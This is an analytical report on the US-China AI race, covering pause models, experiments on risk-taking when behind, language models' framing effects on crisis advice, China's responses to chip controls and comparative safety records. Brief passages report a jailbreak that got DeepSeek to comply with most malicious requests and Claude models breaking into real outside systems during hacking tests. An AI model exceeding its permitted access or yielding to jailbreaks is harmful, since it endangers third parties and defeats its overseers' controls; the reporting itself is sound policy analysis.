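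According to the LessWrong essay, the leader should respond with a pause only if it would notice the laggard resuming, could resume in time to stay ahead, and expects no breakthrough that would let the laggard overtake it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, so the leader can't monitor the laggard and respond, and pausing can invite Subversion. If the leader can do both, the laggard gains much less by cheating.

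Monitoring has to improve as the pause goes on, because in Gan's model computing power keeps growing while both sides hold back. A follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start. Limits on China's chips would therefore make it safer for the United States to pause, although prospect theory suggests they may also make China more willing to gamble.

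*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about who should slow down. It models two companies whose risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced one has moved beyond what safety research can handle. If that risk is high enough, the leader may stop or slow down while the follower races to catch up, and both then advance only as fast as safety research allows. The follower can race without adding to the risk because it stays behind the leader. If the follower slowed down, the leader would be less willing to wait, probably because getting further ahead of a slow rival would be more profitable.

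Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but states care about security as well as profit. A government may be more willing to pause when its rival is far behind and standing still, since it has less to fear. The model still illustrates that a laggard can work fast without being reckless. Copying a system that the leader has already made safe adds much less danger than deploying a new one early, though only if the laggard copies the safety measures too.

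Participants who were behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, contrary to the LessWrong essay's advice. The essay warns against trying to create the hopeless situation it describes. A leader could race harder to convince its rival that the contest is over, but if that failed, both would be moving faster towards a technology that neither could control.

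## Experiments on risk-taking by people who are behind

The race models show when a competitor who is behind would gain by cutting corners, but real people may not behave that way. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. The claim in the title is stronger than the data support.

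### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately: 2.4 units rather than 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

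Each Unsafe move also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. But only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who was certain to lose could therefore earn 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe, with no risk of a setback, so even someone who disliked risk had a reason to choose it when behind.

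Both main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how that player would race, but it did not. This second failure is not good evidence against prospect theory, because the gambles offered only gains and so could not show how players felt about gambling to avoid a loss.

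The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results. About two-thirds of its members were South African, compared with about a quarter of the 60 per cent group. In the main analysis, which adjusts for nationality, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

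With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player could do better by losing on purpose. If both players always choose Unsafe, they tie and earn about 7 units each on average, because a setback usually wipes out their winnings. A player who chooses Safe once and then always Unsafe against such a rival finishes half a step behind and gets no prize, but keeps about 17 units. This player has given up the lead but still takes the risk in nearly every round. A real laggard would have the same incentive only if its own accidents did it little harm.

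### Falling behind or copying the rival

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had not registered this analysis in advance. In one version, each step that a player is ahead reduces their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent (a coefficient of −0.296, with p = 0.048). The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if position made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Another version, which ignores each player's opening move, gives a weaker coefficient of −0.238, with p = 0.113.

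Both coefficients apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. The table shows how being one step further behind changes the odds in each situation, calculated from the first version.

| Moves in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe when one step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34 per cent higher |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8 per cent higher |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 16 per cent lower |
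| Both chose Unsafe | 19 per cent lower |

Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. Players chose Unsafe more often than Safe overall, so the two lower rows probably cover more than half of their decisions. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimate a single effect of position for all four situations, players who are ahead look slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this could be due to chance.

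The design makes the effect of position hard to measure. Luck played no part in a company's progress, so a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Leaders therefore tended to be bolder than the players behind them. This may have hidden some of the effect of falling behind, so the true effect could be larger than the estimates. Experimenters could test this by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

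The rival's last move is a more reliable predictor of what a player does next. If a player had just chosen Safe in a level race, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 84 per cent (p = 0.002). In a second type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the increase was only about a third (p = 0.057).

Players seem to have been copying their rival's move more than reacting to a growing gap. A rival who chooses Unsafe pulls away from a player who chooses Safe, but when both had chosen Unsafe, the gap stayed the same and players responded to the rival's move at least as strongly. If states behave similarly, a leader that openly cuts corners on safety could do more to make a laggard reckless than one that simply moves further ahead.

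The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people act unsafely when a rival does, but only weak evidence that cautious players become less cautious when they are behind. It does not establish that falling behind "drives" unsafe development.

### Weightlifters and laboratory contests

Professional weightlifting offers better evidence about how the size of the gap affects risk-taking. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and only the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts. Athletes announce the weight before every attempt. A heavier weight scores higher if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete is taking, separately from how well they then perform.

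Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different stages of the same competition, so differences in ability don't distort the result. Athletes took more risk as their rank fell from first to sixth. Below sixth they became more cautious, and below seventeenth they took about as much risk as the leader.

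The weights athletes attempted also depended on the distance to their nearest rivals. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those close behind the competitor above and well clear of the one below attempted 1.2 kg more. Those far behind the competitor above, with another close below, attempted 1.2 kg less. These results fit the prediction from some race models that a laggard gambles most when the gap is moderate. Fernández Domingos and Han could not have found this pattern, because they assumed in their analysis that every extra step of distance has the same effect on the odds.

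The weightlifters took only slightly more risk when they were behind. Athletes in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kg more than they did in first place, and each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so their risk of failure rose by only about 2 percentage points. In simpler versions of the analysis, the difference in weight was below 1 kg.

Prizes help to explain which athletes gambled. Risk-taking rose most from first place to second and from third place to fourth, which earns no medal. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) likewise found in the laboratory that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants could win. A government that thinks second place in AI is worth having has less reason to gamble than one that thinks only first place counts.

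Weightlifters attempting the same weight were at least 10 percentage points less likely to succeed when they were in first place than when they were in sixth, which Genakos and Pagliero think is probably due to pressure. If pressure affects AI developers in the same way, the leader could have more accidents without choosing to take more risk.

A leader may also have a reason to copy a laggard's gamble. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had two people each choose between a safe strategy and a risky one, sometimes with one of them starting ahead. In their model, the choices depend on the size of the lead and on how closely the results of the two risky strategies are linked. If the risky strategies always succeed or fail together, the leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble, but if the results are independent, the laggard's gamble might succeed while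 the leader's fails. The participants mostly behaved as the model predicted. Two AI laboratories relying on the same untested method would be close to the case where both succeed or fail together, so a gamble by the laggard could lead the leader to take the same risk.

### Repeating the original prospect theory experiments

Kahneman and Tversky put each of their 1979 questions to at most 141 people. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums of money updated. When they combined the data from all the countries, they counted 94 per cent of the questions as successfully replicated. The theory rests on 13 comparisons between questions, and they confirmed 12 of them. But 77 per cent of the effects they measured in individual countries were smaller than in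 1979.

The switch from avoiding risk over gains to seeking it over losses is the result that matters most for a laggard, but it was also the least reliable. Ruggeri and colleagues found it in only 73 per cent of their tests across questions and countries, while the other main effects appeared in every country.

The reversal depended heavily on the odds. It appeared in all 19 countries when people chose between a guaranteed amount and an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but in only three when they chose between a 25 per cent chance of the smaller amount and a 20 per cent chance of the larger. In the second case, people split almost evenly between the two options, for both gains and losses. As in 1979, people were less inclined to gamble over losses when neither option was a certain loss.

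Mainland China, Hong Kong and Australia were the only three places where all 13 comparisons matched the 1979 results. The 259 mainland participants were not officials, and 86 per cent had a university education, so they are an imperfect guide to the Chinese leadership. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that prospect theory describes only how Westerners think.

### Experiments on politicians

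Politicians might respond to risk differently from other people, because they have chosen a risky career and make important decisions for a living. Linde and Vis gave 46 Dutch members of parliament both gambles for real money and hypothetical political choices. The politicians showed somewhat weaker biases than other people.

Linde and Vis also found that the politicians' reference point seemed to depend more on votes than on policy. An elected government might therefore see falling behind in AI as a loss mainly when it could lose it votes. In that case, prospect theory and gambling for resurrection would predict recklessness in many of the same situations, and it would be hard to tell which explained the government's behavior.

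In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the problem described the same outcomes as gains or as losses. They were also more likely than the citizens to continue with a failing policy because they had already invested in it.

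Both studies suggest that political experience does not remove these biases, but their results differ on whether it weakens them. They used different problems, and 46 people are too few to measure a modest difference precisely. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared many experiments on elites and the public and found that the two groups usually respond in similar ways. It is therefore reasonable to expect framing effects to be about as strong among politicians as among the public.

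The tendency to persist with a failing policy could matter as much for AI as the tendency to gamble when facing losses. A government that has spent heavily on catching up may find it hard to stop, even after it no longer expects to succeed, because it is reluctant to admit that the money was wasted. Its persistence would look like a gamble to escape second place.

### Language models as advisers

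Officials may also ask language models for advice, which learn from human writing. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each scenario, the model chose among three options worth half a point on average: a certain half point, a 50 per cent chance of 1 point and a 25 per cent chance of 2 points. Payne described each situation once as an opportunity for gain and once as a threat of loss. The table shows how often the models chose either of the two risky options.

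| Scenario | Described as a gain | Described as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | 32% | 75% |
| The same dispute in French | 60% | 75% |
| Naval crisis | 45% | 76% |
| Trade dispute | 18% | 12% |
| Business merger | 38% | 34% |
| Career change | 57% | 12% |
| Championship game | 11% | 92% |

Payne concludes that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but the results fit a narrower conclusion, that the models gambled over losses mainly when the scenario described a direct contest with an opponent. The border and naval crises showed clear effects in the direction prospect theory predicts, but the largest effect came from the championship game, which is a civilian scenario. The merger showed almost no effect, and in the career scenario the models took fewer risks when they faced a loss.

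Even in the military scenarios, the models were moderate. When they took a risk, they nearly always chose to match the opponent's forces. In the three English-language scenarios about disputes between states, they chose the most aggressive option once in 720 decisions, compared with 12 times in about 245 decisions in French.

The two descriptions also differed in more than their wording. In the championship game, the score was level in one version, while in the other the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left. Even an unbiased coach who cares only about winning has good reason to gamble when that far behind. In the military scenarios, the loss version stressed that the rival had taken the state's territory, while the gain version presented the crisis as a chance to expand the state's control. A model might recommend force more readily in the loss version because self-defence is easier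 to justify. OpenAI's o3 gave that as one of its reasons in an answer that Payne quotes.

When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, the framing effect disappeared. The two models in this test, GPT-4o and o3, almost always judged the options equally good. When they had to choose one, they always took the certain option.

If a government consulted a model like these during a crisis, the advice it got could depend on how its officials described their position. Officials who said they were losing would get more encouragement to match the rival's forces. In most disputes both sides can plausibly say they are losing, so similar models could push both towards confrontation.

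Officials could reduce this danger by asking the same question in both forms and comparing the answers. Asking the model to calculate the average result of each option would be less reliable, because Payne found that o3 did so correctly in about 85 per cent of its military answers and still took more risks when the scenario described a loss. The French results suggest that the language of the question matters too, and Payne did not test Chinese. Newer models have since replaced all five and may respond differently.

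### From players to states

The players in the AI-race experiment could earn a bonus of no more than £5, but earlier losses seem to influence risk-taking even when the stakes are larger. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2008), Thierry Post, Martijn van den Assem and colleagues studied contestants on a television game show with prizes that could be worth many years' income. Contestants became less cautious after bad luck ruined their earlier expectations, which supports the idea that a recent fall affects risk-taking. They also became less cautious after unusually good luck, so a leader whose advantage is growing faster than expected might take more risks too.

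Most of these experiments studied individuals, but states make decisions through groups. Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher concluded in *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012) that groups usually act more as game theory predicts than individuals do. Group discussion might therefore weaken framing effects on a government's decisions, but it would not remove the ordinary incentive to gamble when second place is worth little. In weightlifting, coaches usually choose the weights, so the extra risk-taking by lifters behind the leaders does not depend on an athlete deciding alone under pressure.

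A race of about nine rounds is also too short to show how a state would respond over several years. A government might gradually accept being behind and stop seeing it as a loss, but players have little time to do so. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how long a setback encourages gambling. They may also miss a government's growing frustration if repeated attempts to catch up fail.

Players in these contests could not sabotage or negotiate with the leader, so the experiments are mainly evidence about cutting corners. Predicting a preventive attack means relying more on history and war games.

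The largest difference is that none of the contests included a disaster that could harm everyone. In the AI-race experiment, a player who suffered a setback lost only their own earnings from the race. A government that cut corners with powerful AI might kill its own citizens, and prospect theory predicts caution when an enormous loss is unlikely but possible. But sharing the danger could weaken that caution. Tan argues that a government that expects its rival to run the same risk anyway may see little benefit in holding back. Experimenters could test which effect is stronger by making a setback for either player wipe out the earnings of both.

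## What China has done while behind in AI

China has trailed the United States in developing large language models from the start, but it has not yet clearly gambled in response. Its companies have found other ways to get computing power and ideas, and its government has used its control of important minerals to bargain. But over the same years, China had good reason to think it could remain competitive.

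### The gap at the end of 2026

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. Up to late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 differ more widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Chinese company released in June. After a third company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the newsletter Interconnects concluded that the gap had shrunk. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute that reached the same conclusion. By November,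 Dan Wang was giving a larger estimate of the gap in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

| Model (2026) | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 2 months | DeepSeek's own test results |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 6 months overall, 4 months in hacking skills | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 3 to 5 months | Interconnects |
| Kimi K3 (July) | A couple of weeks | Fedasiuk |
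| Leading Chinese laboratories (November) | 6 to 9 months | Hoover Institution |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train on public questions, or on others like them, so private tests are better evidence. Across all of CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 had about 13 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, which means it would succeed about 93 per cent of the time where V4 Pro had an even chance. CAISI has a mandate to advance American leadership in AI, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

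Kimi K3's performance relative to American models also varied by test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers report that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

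The Chinese press tends to report the AI gap with the US as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. An 8-point gap on Epoch AI's scale, where GPT-5 scores 150, is only about 5 per cent, but Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

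It is unclear whether the gap between Chinese and American models is widening. It shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows when an American one does, and the main estimates for 2026 are near or within the range that Epoch recorded earlier. The forecast for the next year is worse for China. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

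The gap in computing power is much larger. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack puts it at nine to one. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States.

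Blablová and Rahman, researchers at Epoch, find that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on several technical measures, but that China's top developers still rely mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia. American companies also spend more. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

All estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models are based on the models companies have released. A contributor to the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argues that Anthropic had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released its models within weeks of finishing them. On that reasoning, an apparent gap of less than two months was really about six months. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal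 models far more powerful than their public ones. A Chinese company or government laboratory could also be hiding a strong model, although the chip shortage limits how strong it could be.

### China's responses to the chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules several times. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that the controls are mainly about AI, not chips. Beijing could therefore reasonably see them as an attempt to keep China behind in AI.

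Showing that a Chinese policy was a risk-seeking gamble requires evidence that Beijing chose it over a safer option that was at least as good on average. The table sorts China's main responses by that standard. In it, "substitution" means getting computing power or knowledge by another route, and "bargaining pressure" means harming US interests to win concessions.

| Response | Main dates | Kind of response |
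|---|---|---|
| Making chips at home | State chip fund of 344 billion yuan, May 2024 | Substitution |
| Getting more out of fewer chips | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Substitution |
| Publishing model weights for anyone to download | R1 in January 2025, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | Substitution |
| Renting computing power abroad | Until the US rule of 19 November 2026 | Substitution |
| Training on American models' outputs | American accusations in 2026 | Substitution, with some risk of retaliation |
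| Restricting mineral exports | July 2023, December 2024, April and October 2025 | Bargaining pressure |
| Restricting exports of Chinese AI | Proposed 16 October 2026 | Bargaining pressure, and protection of China's own technology |
| Concentrating on practical uses of AI | National "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | Partial resignation |

Most of these measures would appeal to a government that wants to avoid risk. Better efficiency, for example, is useful whether or not China catches up. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Publishing weights helps a company that is short of chips, because its users can run the model on their own hardware.

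Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a more borderline case. Arbel and Tokson recount Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. American agencies later accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that this was not the only reason for their progress. Distillation is a good bet for a laboratory, because losing its accounts leaves it hardly worse off. If Washington responds with tighter controls, the harm falls mostly on China as a whole. The laboratory therefore resembles the insured bank, which takes risks because others bear much of the loss, more than a state that likes risk.

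#### Minerals

China's restrictions on mineral exports are the best candidate for a gamble. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip export controls. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's rare earths.

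On 9 October 2025 Beijing went much further and claimed authority over foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met, and both governments agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year. Washington's concessions included suspending a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

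The episode is weak evidence about the effect of falling behind in AI. China was willing to take a risk in an area where it was stronger than the United States, but it had good reason to expect the pressure to work and could back down if it didn't, so a risk-neutral government might have done the same. Tariffs were also part of the dispute.

#### Chips that China turned down

In 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. A government desperate to close the gap would have taken every chip it could get. Beijing apparently cared more about building its own chip industry and depending less on the United States, or it was holding out for better chips. Either motive suggests that it thought it had time to catch up.

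#### The two measures of late 2026

China's commerce ministry has drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps, or to technology that is already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft gives Beijing something to bargain with, but it also suggests that officials think China has technology worth protecting, which would be unusual for a government that feels beaten.

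The American rule that took effect on 19 November matters more for the gap. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Renting such computing power had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Nearly all of the Chinese conduct described here came before Chinese laboratories faced the prospect of losing it.

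### How Chinese leaders describe the race

Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must face up to its gaps in AI, and called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications. The AI Plus plan in August set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027, but no target for superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the emphasis on other kinds of progress both to limits on the industry and to Beijing's own priorities. The emphasis would be resignation if it came only from those limits, but Beijing also seems to want AI mainly for its economy, so some of it probably reflects a different goal.

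Chinese officials also talk about AI safety. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. The concern may be sincere, but a country that is behind would also benefit from persuading the leading country to slow down.

The heads of Chinese laboratories are more interested in frontier AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was access to chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three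 to five years at 20 per cent or less.

These executives expected to stay behind but kept building better models, which is consistent with neither panic nor surrender. They also had a reason to sound gloomy, since warnings about chips may bring in money and political support. The state press had a reason to sound optimistic. If officials believe China Daily's claim that the gap is the smallest on record, they may see China's position as a gain, in which case prospect theory would predict caution.

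Some American analysts disagree. George Washington University quotes Greg Levesque, head of Strider Technologies, who thinks China clearly sees an existential race and is determined to finish first. The evidence given there is mainly investment, including more than 250 AI data centres China had built or announced by mid-2024. But China would also need many data centres if it wanted AI for its factories and public services.

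On the available evidence, several Chinese laboratories aim to build superintelligence, but it is not clear that the government does. The arguments that a state falling behind will take desperate risks apply only if its government, not just its laboratories, believes that the winner of the AI race will dominate.

### Whether Chinese laboratories cut more corners

If being behind makes developers careless, Chinese models should have weaker safeguards than American ones, and on the published tests they usually do. In September 2025, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

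CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were better. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, and no publicly known attack hijacked it when it worked as an agent. But it never refused in ten tests that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own.

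The comparison is not quite fair to Chinese developers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its published weights on government servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service, while the American models ran with their companies' extra filters on. Testing without filters is the right way to measure what a criminal could do, since anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, but it is a poorer way to measure how careful Z.ai is.

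Publishing a powerful model's weights is itself risky because nobody can recall them. But American companies also publish weights, and developers in both countries can have commercial reasons to do so. To separate the effect of being behind from the effect of publishing weights, researchers would have to run the same tests on open models from both countries and compare the results.

Since August 2023, Chinese law has also required companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the government before launch, which American law does not. The rules focus largely on political and other banned content, so they do little about dangerous biology, but they delay launches, and a state that wanted to catch up whatever the consequences could have dropped them.

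A comparison of American companies gives some support to the claim that falling behind leads to bigger risks. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and xAI, which were further from the frontier, got a D. Among Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek also got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The grades therefore fit position in the race about as well as they fit nationality. But they don't show that falling behind caused the weaker safety practices, because a company that never cared much about safety might also be behind for unrelated reasons.

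The leading companies cut corners as well. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Companies that test and publish less also report fewer accidents, so counting incidents would not show who is more careful.

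Chinese laboratories seem to publish less about safety and to block fewer dangerous requests, but nobody has shown that being behind is the cause. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier than V4 Pro and appears to have had stronger safeguards, but one comparison between different companies is weak evidence. A better test would follow the same laboratory over several years to see whether its safeguards weakened as it fell further behind.

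### American fear of falling behind

American officials have used the fear of losing to China to argue for developing AI quickly, even though the United States leads. Arbel and Tokson collect several examples. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan made dominance in a global race its main goal. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly were greater than those of imperfect alignment. In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz used the race to argue against European-style regulation, and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that falling behind in AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

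The timing suggests that prospect theory is only part of the explanation. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's safety reporting rules on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The American alarm about R1 came about a week later, and Trump's party had promised to repeal the rules the previous summer. Fear of DeepSeek therefore cannot explain that decision, though it may have made later ones easier to defend. Arbel and Tokson suggest that companies that want to spend less on safety can also use the race as an excuse.

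In July 2026, Kimi K3 provided another test of whether a shrinking lead always makes the leader reckless, which should weaken calls for caution. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American policy as at a crossroads. But ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both governments were voicing concern about AI's risks in September. Amodei made his case for slowing down that month, and AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) said that any slowdown would need matching restraint from China. Accidents at American laboratories had probably changed the debate more than the size of the lead had.

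The United States also acted against China's progress with the November rule on rented computing power. Like preventive attacks, the chip controls are meant to slow a rival's progress, but they don't use force. As in the nuclear cases, the state taking action is the one that is ahead.

### Limits of the Chinese case

China is only one of the countries behind in AI, and it is unusually capable. IAPS suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has no other way to compete. Most other countries are further behind still and have reacted by buying or copying foreign AI, but few of them regard the United States as an enemy. The United States therefore has too few lagging rivals to compare how they behave depending on how far behind they are.

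Secrecy also hides the most important conduct, because successful espionage or sabotage might never become public and governments do not announce that they are considering an attack. The public record can show that China has not openly attacked an AI project, but not how close Chinese leaders have come to approving covert action or whether military laboratories take risks that commercial ones avoid.

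China's restraint has at least three plausible explanations. Its leaders may expect to catch up, doubt that superintelligence is coming, or think that every available gamble is too dangerous. The first two would no longer apply if they became convinced that defeat was near and permanent. One researcher, published by IAPS, estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he estimates about a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage or attack to delay American AI by at least six months. Together, these estimates imply about a 42 per cent chance that China would both expect this loss and cause such a delay. China's conduct since 2022 cannot confirm or refute that figure, because its leaders have not yet shown that they believe they face such a loss.
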